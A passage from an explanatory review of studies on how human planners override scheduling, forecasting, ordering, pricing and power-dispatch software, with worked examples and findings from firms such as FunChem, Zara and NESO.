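Some of this knowledge would stay true if someone entered it in the software, and some would be out of date the next morning. The cases suggest roughly the following division for the five kinds of override that reflect knowledge.

| What the override carries | What the firm could enter once | What arises anew |
|---|---|---|
| Missing constraint | Product weights, operators' breaks, limits on product changes | Little, until products or machines change |
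| Wrong data | A repair to whatever causes a recurring error | Each empty box or misplaced part |
| Known event | A field for expected arrivals | The event, and how far to trust the news of it |
| Missing cost or preference | A value for slack, a charge for awkward sequences | Which customer's order is urgent today |
| Negotiable limit | A penalty for lateness in place of a fixed deadline | What a particular customer will accept this week |

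FunChem's software included none of the constraints Bob worked around, although missing constraints look the easiest to deal with. Boasson asked the person responsible for the next version about this and learned that head office regarded excess inventory as a matter for planning across the whole network. Head office also thought that managers should use cost-benefit analysis to settle the number of shifts and product changes before scheduling began. Bob treated all of these as part of the problem he had to solve each week. Algorithms that infer planners' rules from their past decisions could have listed his constraints, but FunChem would still have had to decide whose job it was to set them.

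At EngineCo, the people who maintained the control system worked in the plant. One of the system's developers said that ideally a worker would report a fault, someone would handle the affected step by hand, and the software would be repaired the next day. An override is then temporary and also serves as a fault report. This fails if the worker doesn't tell anyone, as when a driver fetches a forklift without reporting the problem.

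How much a firm should try to write down also depends on the factory. *A framework decision support in production scheduling tasks* (1997) uses four case studies to illustrate how the best division of work between scheduler and software varies with the type of production. MacCarthy similarly argues that a firm could reduce many compensation tasks by improving its manufacturing, its information systems or how its staff record data.

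### Whether the changes helped

Field researchers have seldom measured whether schedulers' changes improved results. For some overrides, this hardly matters. If a storage tower has stopped reporting empty boxes, the line will run out of parts unless someone intervenes, and a plan that overloads a truck is unusable however well it scores. Once an observer has confirmed the fact behind such an override, the main remaining question is whether the scheduler chose a good remedy.

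Bob's slack is much harder to judge. That would require knowing how much capacity it wasted in quiet weeks and how much disruption it prevented in others, but Boasson watched him build only one schedule. FunChem had never compared its schedulers' work with an optimal schedule. Bob told Boasson that everyone considered the firm's schedulers equally good, then admitted that nobody had a clear definition of a good schedule. His plant did markedly better than FunChem's other plants on every measure, but that may have been because of its managers, machines or customers.

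Schedulers may also invent good reasons after the event. Boasson found that what Bob said always matched what he did, and Bob never needed reminding to think aloud. But Bob had a motive to sound rational, because he had to defend the schedule to a committee of managers. He told Boasson that he normally talks himself through a finished schedule to make sure he can justify each decision, and called this an afterthought to the scheduling. Such a justification can be true without being the reason he made the decision.

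Jackson and colleagues asked schedulers to confirm the findings, which corrects misunderstandings but not the schedulers' self-deception. Boasson cites Liu and colleagues (1993), who found that people monitoring their own performance were reluctant to call it suboptimal and slow to notice when it was.

MacCarthy summarises a more sceptical study by Vernon (2001), who observed the production manager of a lingerie factory before and during the introduction of MRP software. The manager spent much of his time gathering information and dealing with problems, and Vernon questioned whether all of this added value. With the new system, scheduling became more open, and he shared it with the line supervisors. A scheduler's expertise may therefore look indispensable partly because no one else receives the information.

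Studies of one or a few schedulers can't show how common overrides are. Halsall and colleagues' (1994) survey of smaller British manufacturers, also in MacCarthy's review, found that many often had to adjust or override their schedules. More than 60% had staff whose main job was scheduling.

### What planners want explained

Most of this fieldwork is about twenty years old or older, but planners still change schedules by hand. For *Assessing stakeholder perspectives on the explainability of AI solutions*, Heider, Albrecht and colleagues (2026) worked with a large manufacturer where a simple optimizer sets the order of jobs and planners have to adjust its output every day. Before replacing the optimizer, the researchers asked what the planners would need to know about a recommendation to trust it. All 11 production planners responsible for the firm's German sites filled in a 31-question paper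 questionnaire, with researchers present to clarify anything ambiguous.

The questions covered repairing the schedule after a delivery fails to arrive and planning the order of jobs for the days ahead. For repairs, the researchers already had a solver that could find the optimum in an acceptable time, but some of its assumptions may be false because the firm's databases are incomplete. Heider and colleagues note that planners can quickly check a strict rule if they see that it has excluded a job, but find it much harder to judge how an optimizer has traded one preference against another.

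All 11 planners thought that AI could help them, although two expected this only for a few tasks. Six said they would not trust a repaired schedule without further information, and eight said the same about daily planning. None would trust the software with repairs just because it had done them well before. Seven wanted both a description of each solution and an explanation of how the software had found it.

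When asked what the standard display should explain about a solution, eight planners chose why a schedule might break a constraint and still be worth using, five chose the constraints themselves, and four chose the assumptions developers had made. Seven wanted to see the three best schedules, while only two were content with the best one. These preferences suit people who know that some constraints are negotiable and some data are wrong. A planner who can see which constraint excluded her preferred sequence can tell whether to phone a customer, correct a stock count or leave the schedule alone.

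They wanted the explanations to be short. Nine said everything about the search process should fit in a tooltip, the small box that appears when a user points at something on the screen. Eight wanted a notice if the software had found its answer near the end of its computing time, because they might then let it run longer. But eight also asked for a detailed description of the algorithms, which would be hard to fit in a tooltip. In their answers, older staff were not much more sceptical than younger ones, although management had expected them to be.

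These are the stated wishes of 11 people at one firm about a system they had not yet used. The planners said AI did not threaten their jobs, partly because they have knowledge the computer systems can't access. The episodes at EngineCo and FunChem support this claim, though planners would also like it to be true. Heider and colleagues didn't test whether explanations lead planners to keep good recommendations and override bad ones. They plan to introduce the new optimizers and adjust the explanations during day-to-day use.

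## Company records of adjusted demand forecasts

A firm can find out whether planners' adjustments improve its demand forecasts if it saves the software's forecast, the planner's adjusted forecast and the demand that followed. *Phorecaster365* (2026), a design for forecasting drug sales, keeps the forecast from every stage for this purpose.

FVA is the software's error minus the adjusted forecast's error. Suppose the depot's planner adjusts the forecasts for three juices one evening, in crates:

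| Juice | Software's forecast | Adjusted forecast | Demand | Software's error | Adjusted error | FVA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apple | 100 | 98 | 90 | 10 | 8 | +2 |
| Orange | 80 | 77 | 70 | 10 | 7 | +3 |
| Pear | 50 | 66 | 52 | 2 | 14 | −12 |
| Total | | | | 22 | 29 | −7 |

Two of the three adjustments helped, but the total error rose from 22 crates to 29 because of the adjustment for pear juice. The planner was right that the software's pear forecast was too low, but she added 16 crates when 2 would have been enough. An adjustment reduces the error only if it goes in the right direction and is less than twice the size of the software's error, so for pear juice any increase below 4 crates would have helped.

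To compare products that sell in different quantities, analysts usually divide each error by demand. The average of these percentages, the mean absolute percentage error, rises from 9.7% to 15.3% in the example. The median, or middle value, falls from 11.1% to 10.0% because it isn't affected by the size of the pear forecast's error. The planner's adjustments therefore seem harmful when judged by the mean but useful when judged by the median, and the same thing happens in real company data.

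### Four British companies

The best-known study of company records of adjusted forecasts is *Effective forecasting and judgmental adjustments* (Fildes, Goodwin, Lawrence and Nikolopoulos, 2009), which covers forecasts from a pharmaceutical company, a food manufacturer, a maker of cleaning products and a national retailer. An earlier version, *Producing more efficient demand forecasts* (Fildes, Goodwin and colleagues, 2006), includes 66,068 forecasts for 1,536 SKUs, with the software's forecast, the final forecast and the actual demand for each.

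The software made its forecasts from past sales, and forecasting, marketing, production and sales staff then met to agree on any changes. Planners adjusted 92% of forecasts at the food manufacturer and just over 60% at each of the other two manufacturers. At the retailer they adjusted 14% in one product group and 8% in another. The retailer supplied most of the records, so only 19% of all forecasts were adjusted.

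Adjusting forecasts took a lot of time. Fildes and Goodwin (2007), in *Good and Bad Judgment in Forecasting*, report that the pharmaceutical company held 17 review meetings a month, which used about 80 hours of managers' time. The retailer's four forecasters had more than 26,000 forecasts to make each week, which probably explains why they left most of them unadjusted.

The results depended heavily on whether planners raised or lowered the forecast. The means below leave out the most extreme 2% of errors.

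| Adjusted forecasts | Number | Mean error: software → adjusted | Median error: software → adjusted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manufacturers, raised | 4,013 | 29.1% → 39.6% | 20.2% → 17.6% |
| Manufacturers, lowered | 3,392 | 46.9% → 26.6% | 20.7% → 15.7% |
| Retailer, raised | 3,049 | 32.1% → 64.9% | 21.2% → 43.2% |
| Retailer, lowered | 2,409 | 40.9% → 28.5% | 25.0% → 20.9% |

When planners lowered a forecast, both the typical error and the mean error fell, for the manufacturers and the retailer alike. The retailer's increases roughly doubled the error. The manufacturers' increases slightly improved the typical forecast, but a minority of very bad ones raised the mean error.

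Measuring accuracy by percentage error also puts upward adjustments at a disadvantage. A forecast of 100 when demand is 50 has an error of 100%, but a forecast of 50 when demand is 100 has an error of only 50%. A forecast can't be more than 100% too low, but there is no limit to how far it can be too high. The choice of measure may therefore explain some of the apparent loss of accuracy from the manufacturers' upward adjustments.

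The manufacturers' planners cut the mean error by 3.6 percentage points across all their adjustments, both increases and reductions. Fildes and Goodwin add that the gain would have been over 20 points if the firms had banned increases, but that figure matches the gain on the lowered forecasts alone. Averaged over all 7,405 adjusted forecasts, the gain would have been about 9 points, still more than double the actual gain.

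Increases and reductions can't be compared fairly, though, because planners chose which forecasts to change. The software's mean error was 47% on the forecasts the manufacturers lowered and 29% on those they raised, so reductions had more room to improve accuracy. The planners also left 3,174 forecasts unchanged. These had a mean error of 60.5% and a median error of 13.6%, which suggests that the planners missed a few forecasts with very large errors. FVA measures the effect of the adjustments they made, so it can't show what adjusting the other forecasts would have done. Comparisons between individual planners have a similar problem. *Phorecaster365* warns that a firm may give the difficult cases to particular people.

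#### Large and small adjustments

Larger adjustments were more often in the right direction. Fildes and colleagues split the adjustments at the median size and counted how often demand turned out to be on the side of the software's forecast that the planner expected:

| Adjustment | Smaller half | Larger half |
|---|---|---|
| Manufacturers, raised | 55% | 74% |
| Manufacturers, lowered | 63% | 79% |
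| Retailer, raised | 36% | 61% |
| Retailer, lowered | 77% | 82% |

Fildes and Goodwin think this is because a large change takes courage. A manager who raises a forecast by half will have to explain herself if she is wrong, so she probably has a good reason. Small changes may be hedges against unreliable news, or a way for forecasters to show that they are doing their job. A consultant told them that people at review meetings change more of the forecasts they see early on than the ones they see later, but this is only an anecdote.

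### Six datasets

Results from four companies may not apply elsewhere. Fildes, Goodwin and De Baets therefore gathered public data from six studies, about 147,000 forecasts, and analysed them in the same way in *Forecast value added in demand planning* (2025). Adjustments typically improved accuracy and reduced bias for just over half of SKUs. Increases were again more likely to make forecasts worse, while reductions typically helped, particularly large ones. Their earlier article for practitioners on the same datasets, *Judgmental Adjustments in Demand Planning* (2023), also notes that smaller adjustments had smaller effects on performance.

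Improvement in just over half of cases is a weak result. A planner who knew nothing and made tiny random changes would improve about half of the forecasts by luck. Larger random changes would improve fewer than half, because some changes in the right direction would overshoot. The result is slightly more impressive when counted by SKU, since luck partly averages out over a product's history.

Results also vary widely between datasets. *Service-level anchoring in demand forecasting* (Fahimnia, Tan and Tahirov, 2024) cites a 2023 version of the analysis in which improvements ranged from 37.5% to 77.5% for bias and from 16.5% to 84.4% for FVA. These are presumably shares of SKUs, like the main result. If so, adjustments improved accuracy for about one product in six in the worst dataset and five in six in the best. A firm can't tell from the pooled average where it falls in this range, so it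 has to compute FVA from its own records.

#### Did the planners know anything?

Fildes and colleagues found only weak evidence that planners made effective use of relevant information the algorithm lacked. The planners seemed to respond to cues that were irrelevant or not very informative. Fildes and Goodwin (2024) suggested in a talk on the same data, *Judgmental adjustments of computer-based forecasts*, that a large error in the previous forecast might be one reason planners adjust the next one. If a wedding party buys 80 crates of juice from the depot's shops on Monday, the software's forecast for that day will be much too low, but raising Tuesday's forecast in response will usually make that forecast less accurate.

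If planners make full use of last week's sales and last week's forecast error, neither should help predict this week's error. In the four-company data, Fildes and colleagues found that such past figures, together with the software's forecast, accounted for about three-quarters of the variation in the errors of the retailer's raised forecasts, but only about a tenth for the pharmaceutical company's lowered forecasts. Much of the retailer's pattern may come from a habit of forecasting too high, which would make one week's overshoot predict the next.

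This test shows that planners misused information in the records, but it can't show directly that they had no private information, which by definition isn't in the records. Firms could capture that information by logging the reason for each adjustment. In a survey of 149 forecasters, 69% of companies claimed to do so, but Fildes and Goodwin found that none of the four companies they observed collected the reasons effectively.

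The direction of the adjustments is better evidence. A planner with reliable news of higher demand should at least be right that the software's forecast is too low, but 34% of the manufacturers' increases and 51% of the retailer's were in the wrong direction. Timing errors do not seem to explain the manufacturers' results. If planners had been right about a promotion but expected its effect a month too early, very few of the adjustments that followed a wrong one should have been wrong as well. Fildes and colleagues found that 33% were.

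### Why planners raise forecasts too far

In the four-company study, planners were reasonably good at choosing which forecasts to lower and by how much. The manufacturers' planners lowered forecasts that were typically 14% too high, leaving them about 2% too low. When they raised forecasts that were typically about 10% too low, they overshot, typically by 9%. The retailer's planners raised forecasts that had no typical bias, and these ended up 39% too high.

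Fildes and Goodwin attribute the manufacturers' overshooting mainly to optimism. Planners overestimate how much a promotion or price cut will raise demand, and colleagues in sales and marketing encourage this optimism. These colleagues have less reason to exaggerate bad news, so a planner who lowers a forecast is probably more realistic.

Some of the bias may be deliberate. Fildes and colleagues cite a 1994 study of product managers at a multinational, in which 92% of forecasters thought that organisational politics influenced their forecasts. A sales team might want a high forecast so that the factory makes plenty of stock, or to match a target it has promised to meet. In *Coordinating judgmental forecasting*, Pennings, van Dalen and Rook (2019) tested a scheme for coping with such intentional biases and found that it cut biases by 35% in an experiment. They argue that firms have to separate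 intentional biases from unintentional ones. Training might make over-optimistic forecasters more careful, but it won't remove a sales team's reason to inflate a forecast.

Planners may also fear running out of stock. Fahimnia and colleagues report that 63.9% of the forecasters surveyed thought forecasting too little cost more than forecasting too much. They may well be right about the cost, but a forecast is the wrong place to allow for it. If demand is likely to be 500 crates and the planner enters 550 to be safe, an optimizer that adds its own safety margin of 50 will recommend 600, and the depot will pay for two safety margins.

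This confusion explains much of the retailer's poor record. Fildes and Goodwin learned that its forecasters often reported, as a forecast, their estimate of how much stock would be enough on all but the busiest weeks. As predictions of demand, 83% of their increases were too large or in the wrong direction. Some of the increases may have been sensible as stock levels, but nobody had worked out what chance of running out the retailer should accept or checked whether the adjustments left it with too much stock. The accuracy figures are therefore weak evidence of whether these planners cost the retailer money.

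People mix up forecasts and stock targets even when told not to. Fahimnia and colleagues ran an experiment with 313 participants, over 85% of them experienced forecasters, using sales histories based on data from two Australian consumer goods companies. Some participants saw a target of having enough stock 98.5% of the time, and others saw one of 85%. High targets led people to forecast too much demand, especially during promotions. Whether the product was perishable made no clear difference, although overstocking fresh food is expensive.

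Company forecast records seldom include costs or profit, so unlike the spare-parts experiment by Kesavan and colleagues, they can't show whether more accurate forecasts helped the firm financially.

### Correcting adjustments with a formula

If planners make the same mistakes repeatedly, a firm can let them adjust the forecast and then correct the adjustment. Fildes and colleagues report that this kind of debiasing improved the adjusted forecasts in the pooled data.

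The 2006 version of the four-company study shows in detail how one such procedure works. Fildes and colleagues used past data to estimate the two weights, a and b, in this formula:

corrected forecast = a × software's forecast + b × planner's adjustment

They estimated the weights separately for each company and for increases and reductions. This is a form of damping that can shrink increases and reductions by different amounts and can also correct the software's forecast. Suppose a firm's records give a = 1, with b = 0.3 for increases and 0.9 for reductions. If the software forecasts 500 crates, a planner's increase of 100 becomes 30, for a forecast of 530, and a reduction of 100 becomes 90, for a forecast of 410.

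A formula tends to look more accurate on the data used to fit it than on new data, so Fildes and colleagues estimated the weights on roughly the first 80% of the records and tested them on the rest. The mean errors in the test were as follows.

| Forecasts | Software | Adjusted by planner | Corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manufacturers, raised | 32.3% | 42.5% | 32.9% |
| Manufacturers, lowered | 52.6% | 29.8% | 28.6% |
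| Retailer, raised | 30.3% | 47.7% | 27.4% |
| Retailer, lowered | 35.2% | 23.6% | 18.9% |

Correcting the manufacturers' increases removed almost 10 percentage points of error, but the corrected forecasts were no better than the software's unadjusted ones. Their median error was lower, however, at 18.9% compared with 21.0% for the software, so the increases probably contained some useful information. The manufacturers' reductions needed little correction because their weight was already close to the best one. The correction helped the retailer most, perhaps partly because the formula turned its stock targets back into forecasts.

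They also tried blocking the smaller half of adjustments. Although small changes are often wrong, this didn't improve accuracy overall. Many small reductions were in the right direction but didn't go far enough, and the worst errors came from large increases, which the ban still allowed.

Correction has drawbacks that the test doesn't include. Planners may put less effort into adjustments that a formula will change. Their biases may also shift after training or a change of staff, so the firm would have to keep re-estimating the weights.

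Another approach gives the planner's forecast to a statistical model as one more input, and the model estimates how much weight to give it. Baecke, De Baets and Vanderheyden (2017), in *Investigating the added value of integrating human judgement into statistical demand forecasting*, used weekly forecasts from an international publisher to compare this approach with a model that treated the experts' predictions as restrictions on the forecast. Using the predictions as an input improved accuracy in every scenario, although the gain was smaller where restrictions worked well. They then fed the forecasts into an optimizer that decided how much to send to each shop, and profit was higher with the predictions as an input than as restrictions.

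### When the software improves

The software in the four-company study was poor. Repeating the last sales figure gave a lower median error than the retailer's software, both for the forecasts planners changed and for those they left alone. Fildes and colleagues suspected that planners were often compensating for poor software instead of responding to news. If so, planners' changes should improve forecasts less when the software is good.

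Khosrowabadi and colleagues examined 30 million machine-learning forecasts from 2019 for a large European retailer, one for each product, shop and day. Planners' adjustments depended mainly on a product's price, its freshness and whether it was on discount. Large increases were common and often inaccurate, while large reductions were rarer but more accurate. On average, the adjustments did not improve accuracy. This matches the older pattern, but better software isn't necessarily the reason, because adjustments also reduced overall accuracy at the retailer in the four-company study.

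A comparison within one company would be more convincing. The multinational retailer in Walton College's summary (2026) switched from a traditional forecasting model to an AI-based one, which let researchers study adjustments to both. Planners noticed when the algorithm improved and made smaller adjustments. However, McKinley, Brau and Aloysius report that planners made significantly larger adjustments to AI-based forecasts than to traditional ones, and reacted more strongly when AI forecasts performed poorly. The summary suggests that planners expect more of AI and are more disappointed when it fails. Unfamiliarity with the new system or changes in the market between the two periods might account for some of the difference. The size of an adjustment also doesn't show whether it helped.

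The value of planners' changes may depend on the product and the forecast horizon. Revilla, Saenz and colleagues (2023), in *Human–Artificial Intelligence Collaboration in Prediction*, studied a consumer goods company's machine-learning forecasts for a large Chinese online retailer. They randomly assigned 1,888 SKUs to three levels of human involvement, from none to a review at every step, and kept each SKU at the same level for 50 weeks. The company's 15 forecasters, each with more than four years' experience, could take account of promotions, stock shortages and news from other departments.

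Human involvement helped most with long-range forecasts under low uncertainty, as with established products, and least with short-range forecasts under high uncertainty. This fits poorly with the view that planners are most useful in turbulent conditions. Revilla and colleagues argue that people mistake random variation for meaningful change when demand is erratic and past data are scarce. Random assignment makes their comparison stronger than ordinary company records, in which planners choose which forecasts to adjust. But the analysis used only results from the final week, in April 2020, early in the pandemic, so the findings may not hold in ordinary times.

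Newer software may also take over some of planners' reasoning about context. *Bridging the Last Mile of Time Series Forecasting with LLM Agents* (2026) describes a system in which a language model revises a statistical forecast, choosing from a limited set of changes and giving evidence for each. In *AI Agents for Inventory Control* (2026), language models improved on standard inventory algorithms by detecting shifts in demand, using knowledge of the seasons and identifying supply disruptions. People working with the models improved the results further through the same kind of reasoning, for example by ordering fewer blazers than the model suggested in summer and more as autumn approached. That sort of adjustment requires no private information, so better models may eventually make it unnecessary, but someone would still have to supply information about the street fair.

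## Company records of changed store orders and markdown prices

Unlike forecast records, records of changed orders and prices don't show how the software's choice would have turned out. Two studies have still drawn conclusions from such output overrides, and these are nearly opposite. Supermarket managers who ordered early seem to have been avoiding a cost that the software didn't account for, whereas Zara managers who marked prices down early seem to have been following an old habit that reduced revenue.

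### Supermarket managers who ordered early

Store ordering software typically checks the stock of each product at set intervals. If stock has fallen below a reorder point, the software orders enough full cases to bring it back up. The reorder point rises when the software forecasts strong sales. Before a busy weekend, many products can therefore fall below their reorder points at once, and the store gets a very large delivery.

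Van Donselaar, Gaur and colleagues (2010) studied how managers at five stores of a supermarket chain changed recommended orders. Their paper, *Ordering Behavior in Retail Stores and Implications for Automated Replenishment*, used records of orders, shipments and checkout sales for 19,417 product-store combinations. The managers consistently moved orders from peak days to earlier, quieter ones.

Suppose the software orders 20 cases for Tuesday and 60 for Friday, at a shop whose staff can shelve 40 cases a day. Shelving the other 20 on Friday takes $12 of overtime, at $0.60 a case. If the manager moves 20 cases to Tuesday, she avoids the overtime but holds those cases three days longer, which costs $1.20 at 2 cents per case per day. Her override saves the shop $10.80, but software that counts only holding costs would score it as a $1.20 loss.

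The choice of products to move forward is evidence that managers were avoiding handling costs. The amount they moved forward depended on how much free shelf space a product had and how large a case was compared with average sales. Handling costs would explain why shelf space matters, because staff can put an early delivery straight on the shelf if there is room, but otherwise have to carry it to the back room and handle it again later.

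Uncertain demand, errors in the expected weekly sales pattern and the variety of similar products also helped to explain the changes. All three fit a second motive, to avoid running out. Van Donselaar and colleagues treat wide variety as a sign that shoppers don't easily accept a substitute, so the store is more likely to lose the sale when a shelf is empty. They concluded that managers improved on the software by considering both handling costs and the extra sales from better-stocked shelves.

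A manager who evens out deliveries presumably makes her own week easier too. Her interests and the chain's are probably the same here, because the chain pays for the handling.

#### A rule learned from the managers

Van Donselaar and colleagues then used their regression results to build a rule that moves the software's orders forward, much as the managers did. They took the idea from Bowman's theory that managers decide well on average but inconsistently. The rule spread the handling work more evenly than the managers had, with about the same average days of inventory. They therefore argued in their 2007 working paper that store managers add value and that a rule imitating them can do better.

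The estimated gain is in workload balance, not profit. A more even week saves money only if the store can cut overtime or use its staff better. The researchers did at least test the rule on fresh data. They looked for explanations in three stores and tested the rule in two others, according to *Discretion in Automated Supermarket Replenishment* (Özdemir and Tenhiälä, 2025 or later), which followed the same design.

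An optimizer can also move orders forward without copying managers' decisions, if its model includes the workload. *Order Advancement in a Multi-Item Two-Echelon System* (Ten Hagen, 2022) presents such a model for a large Dutch retail chain, where uneven orders overloaded the distribution centre. On the chain's data, moving orders forward cut the centre's capacity shortage by 50% without causing major problems in the stores. The reduction could reach 70% if the stores kept slightly more stock in their back rooms. These results were calculated from past data, but they show why a firm would want to know whether its managers' overrides reflect a cost missing from the model.

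### Zara managers who cut prices early

Before Zara had pricing software, each country manager received a weekly report on every price category, a set of similar products that had to share one price. The report estimated how long each category's stock would last at the current rate of sales. If the stock would last beyond the end of the clearance sale, the manager usually marked it down. She might also cut a price to merge two categories. Zara's rules kept merged categories together for the rest of the sale, so she had one fewer price to set each week.

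Selling everything can bring in less money than leaving some stock unsold. Suppose a country's stores have 300 coats left at €50, sell 50 a week and have four weeks to go. At that price they will sell 200 coats for €10,000 and have 100 left over. If cutting the price to €30 would sell all 300, revenue would be €9,000. The old rule calls for the cut, while software that maximises revenue would keep the price at €50.

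In a 2008 pilot in two countries, the software raised clearance revenue by 5.8%. Zara also paid managers an incentive proportional to the revenue they generated, so it expected them to follow the recommendations voluntarily. Caro and Sáez de Tejada Cuenca studied the managers' decisions in seven sales campaigns, from winter 2010 to winter 2013, using 374,366 observations of women's clothing. In the first campaign, the median recommendation was to leave the price unchanged, but managers' median markdown was 19.9%.

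| Winter 2010 | Zara-owned stores | Franchises |
|---|---|---|
| Managers followed the recommended price | 61.0% | 46.4% |
| Managers set a lower price | 22.6% | 38.5% |
| Managers set a higher price | 16.4% | 15.1% |
| Change in the chance of an override for each extra week needed to sell out | +0.9 points | +1.0 points |
| Change in the chance of an override for each extra price category | +2.6 points | −1.5 points |

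One extra week of stock made little difference to the likelihood of an override, but some categories had enough stock to last many weeks beyond the sale. In countries where Zara owned the stores, an extra ten weeks would make an override roughly 9 percentage points more likely. Overrides were also larger when the stock would take longer to sell. When managers overrode the software, they typically ended up with one category fewer than it recommended. Both patterns would be expected from managers who still used the old rule.

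When they had more prices to set, managers of Zara-owned stores overrode the software more, apparently to simplify their work by merging categories, while franchise managers overrode it slightly less. Caro and Sáez de Tejada Cuenca suggest that peer comparison may explain the difference. Managers of Zara-owned stores all set prices at the Spanish headquarters and may have wanted to prove themselves, whereas franchise managers worked at separate companies.

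#### A score and something to compare it with

The software's screen was modelled on the old reports, so it still emphasised stock and the speed of sales. In summer 2011, Zara added the measure that the software was maximising, which was clearance revenue as a percentage of what the initial stock would have fetched at regular prices. For example, €55,000 of clearance revenue from stock worth €100,000 at regular prices would score 55. Adding the measure had no significant effect on adherence to the software's recommendations.

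A year later, Zara began showing each manager's score from the same week of the previous year beside the current one. A score of 55 means little by itself, but it suggests a problem if last year's was 61. Adherence among franchise managers then rose by about 9.5 percentage points relative to managers of Zara-owned stores.

Zara made each change for everyone at once, so this was not a randomised experiment. Managers of Zara-owned stores were also an imperfect comparison group, because they had helped design the changes and may have responded to them. If the new display raised their adherence too, the comparison understates the display's effect.

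Adherence rose most, by 15.3 points, among the least adherent quarter of franchise managers and fell by 4.7 points among the most adherent quarter. Part of this pattern may be chance, because managers with unusually high or low adherence in one campaign tend to be closer to average in the next. After the 2011 change, which had no clear average effect, adherence in the top quarter fell by 16.1 points. This kind of chance wouldn't explain the rise in average adherence after the 2012 change, but even after that rise the average stayed below 70%.

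### Telling a hidden cost from a bias

Override logs from the two firms would look much the same, because planners at both often acted earlier than the software proposed, and facts about the stock helped predict when they would. The logs alone would not establish the planners' reasons. The Zara managers might have been avoiding the cost of storing unsold coats, and the supermarket managers might just have been nervous about empty shelves. Early orders can be interpreted either way, and *The Value of Auto-Replenishment* (2022), a field experiment, treats them as non-compliance that may come from bias.

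With data on shelf space, case sizes and daily sales, researchers could check whether the supermarket managers moved the products they would be expected to move if they were concerned about handling and availability. The revised rule provided a second check, because it evened out the work without needing more stock than the managers had held.

The argument that bias explains the overrides at Zara depends on information from outside the log. The pilot had shown that the software's prices could raise revenue, and the managers' incentives also depended on revenue, so they had no obvious reason to prefer empty shelves. Merging categories quickly did not help Zara finish the sale early, because the company and local regulations fixed its length. Caro and Sáez de Tejada Cuenca could also compare the overrides with a written description of the old rule.

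The display change is further evidence against the idea that managers were avoiding a real cost, because they would then have had little reason to change their behaviour when Zara showed them last year's score. This isn't conclusive, since a display that emphasises revenue might also lead managers to neglect a real cost. Caro and Sáez de Tejada Cuenca acknowledge that their data can't prove which bias affected the managers. Managers who distrusted the software's forecasts might have fallen back on the old rule without being attached to it. A wish to clear stock also doesn't explain why they set about one price in six above the recommendation.

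#### Cuts made after a product sold out

Both studies explain a general pattern, but a firm may want to know which individual overrides to question. Özdemir and Tenhiälä tried to identify one kind of mistaken override at an upmarket European supermarket chain. Their main data contain 20,787 ordering decisions for packaged meat and ready meals at three stores. These products spoil quickly, unlike those in the earlier supermarket study.

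They suspected that staff mistook sales for demand. Suppose a shop has 12 ready meals and sells the last one at noon. The software estimates that the shop could have sold 20 that day and orders accordingly. A manager who looks only at the 12 sales may think the order is too large and cut it, which makes the shop more likely to run out again.

Staff reduced the quantity in about 15% of the software's proposed orders when the product had not recently run out, and in 21% when it had run out in the previous week. Özdemir and Tenhiälä found that cuts made after a stockout were more likely than other cuts to lead to another stockout, even after accounting for the size of the cut. Staff were also more likely to cut an order that was large compared with their own recent orders. An order's relative size predicted cuts better than a recent stockout did, but cuts to these large orders were less likely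 to leave the shelf empty.

These findings suggest blocking only the order cuts that staff make soon after a stockout, rather than banning overrides altogether. Özdemir and Tenhiälä simulated this using data from two other stores. The stores would have run out of stock less often, and their inventory costs would have risen slightly. Some of the blocked cuts may still have been sensible, for example if a regular customer had told staff that she was going on holiday. The simulation also assumes that staff would not respond by cutting other orders.

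### What would have happened otherwise

For the supermarkets, researchers can calculate how the software's original orders would have spread the work, but they can only estimate how many sales the stores would have lost by following those orders.

At Zara, the revenue measure improved between winter 2010 and winter 2013 as adherence rose. But the clothes and economic conditions also changed over those three years, managers gained experience with the software, and the number of countries in the data grew from 56 to 84. The improvement therefore can't safely be attributed to higher adherence.

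The 2008 pilot is better evidence of the software's average effect, but it can't show which overrides were mistakes. Suppose managers override 40 prices, of which 30 lose €100 each and 10 gain €200 each. Banning all the overrides would gain the firm €1,000, while blocking only the 30 bad ones would gain €3,000. Ordinary records can't separate the 30 from the 10, and measuring even the average loss from overrides would require a field experiment.

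## Dispatch records from power grids and trucking

Store records can't show what a rejected price would have earned. Power grid records come closer to showing the result of a rejected recommendation, because power plants state their prices in advance. When a control room passes over a cheap plant, an analyst can look up what that plant would have charged.

Economic dispatch means choosing the cheapest set of plants that can meet demand without breaking any limit on the network. Suppose a region needs 100 MWh (megawatt-hours) in the next half hour, and three plants can supply it:

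| Plant | Available | Price per MWh |
|---|---|---|
| A | 80 MWh | £40 |
| B | 50 MWh | £60 |
| C | 50 MWh | £75 |

The cheapest choice is 80 MWh from A and 20 MWh from B, for £4,400. If the line from B can carry only 10 MWh, the control room has to take the other 10 MWh from C, which adds £150. If the line has room but an engineer takes 10 MWh from C anyway, that also adds £150. In Great Britain, the second case counts as a skip, because the control room passed over a cheaper available action. An analyst can tell the two cases apart only by knowing whether the line had room.

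### How Great Britain counts skips

The National Energy System Operator (NESO) keeps supply and demand equal through a market called the Balancing Mechanism. Plants and batteries submit offers to raise their output and bids to lower it, and control room engineers decide which to accept. *Positive progress on skip rates and next steps*, by NESO's director of system operations, Craig Dyke, reports over 200,000 balancing actions in June 2026.

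For each five-minute interval, NESO works out which offers or bids would have met the need most cheaply. The skip rate is the volume of these that the engineers didn't accept, divided by the total volume they did accept. NESO's *Dispatch Transparency Forum* (2026) illustrates this with eleven 1 MWh blocks, ranked by price. The control room needs five blocks and accepts the 1st, 2nd, 5th, 6th and 9th cheapest. It skips the 3rd and 4th, so the skip rate is 2/5, or 40%.

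NESO first removes the options that engineers could not have used. These include offers from wind farms and from plants that need more than half an hour's notice, as well as actions taken to deal with network limits. Since late 2025, it has also published a version that leaves out mandatory frequency response, which some plants provide by adjusting their output automatically when the grid's frequency drifts.

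Removing options from the calculation can change the rate a lot, even though the engineers' decisions stay the same. In NESO's illustration, the 3rd block belongs to a plant that is providing frequency response, and the engineers accepted one of the more expensive blocks to prepare another plant to do the same. Without these two blocks, the control room needs 4 MWh and has skipped only 1 MWh, so the rate falls to 25%.

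The skip rate also does not measure the size of the price difference. Passing over a battery for a plant that costs £1 more counts the same as passing it over for one that costs £100 more.

### Fewer skips, but more batteries to skip

Dyke reports that the overall skip rate fell from 43% in January 2025 to 32% in December. Kirk Wilson, Echbima and colleagues (2026), in *Dispatch Efficiency Beyond Energy*, a presentation by NESO staff, give monthly figures that continue into 2026:

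| | January | February | March | April | May |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 43% | 41% | 38% | 42% | 39% |
| 2026 | 31% | 29% | 30% | 31% | 30% |

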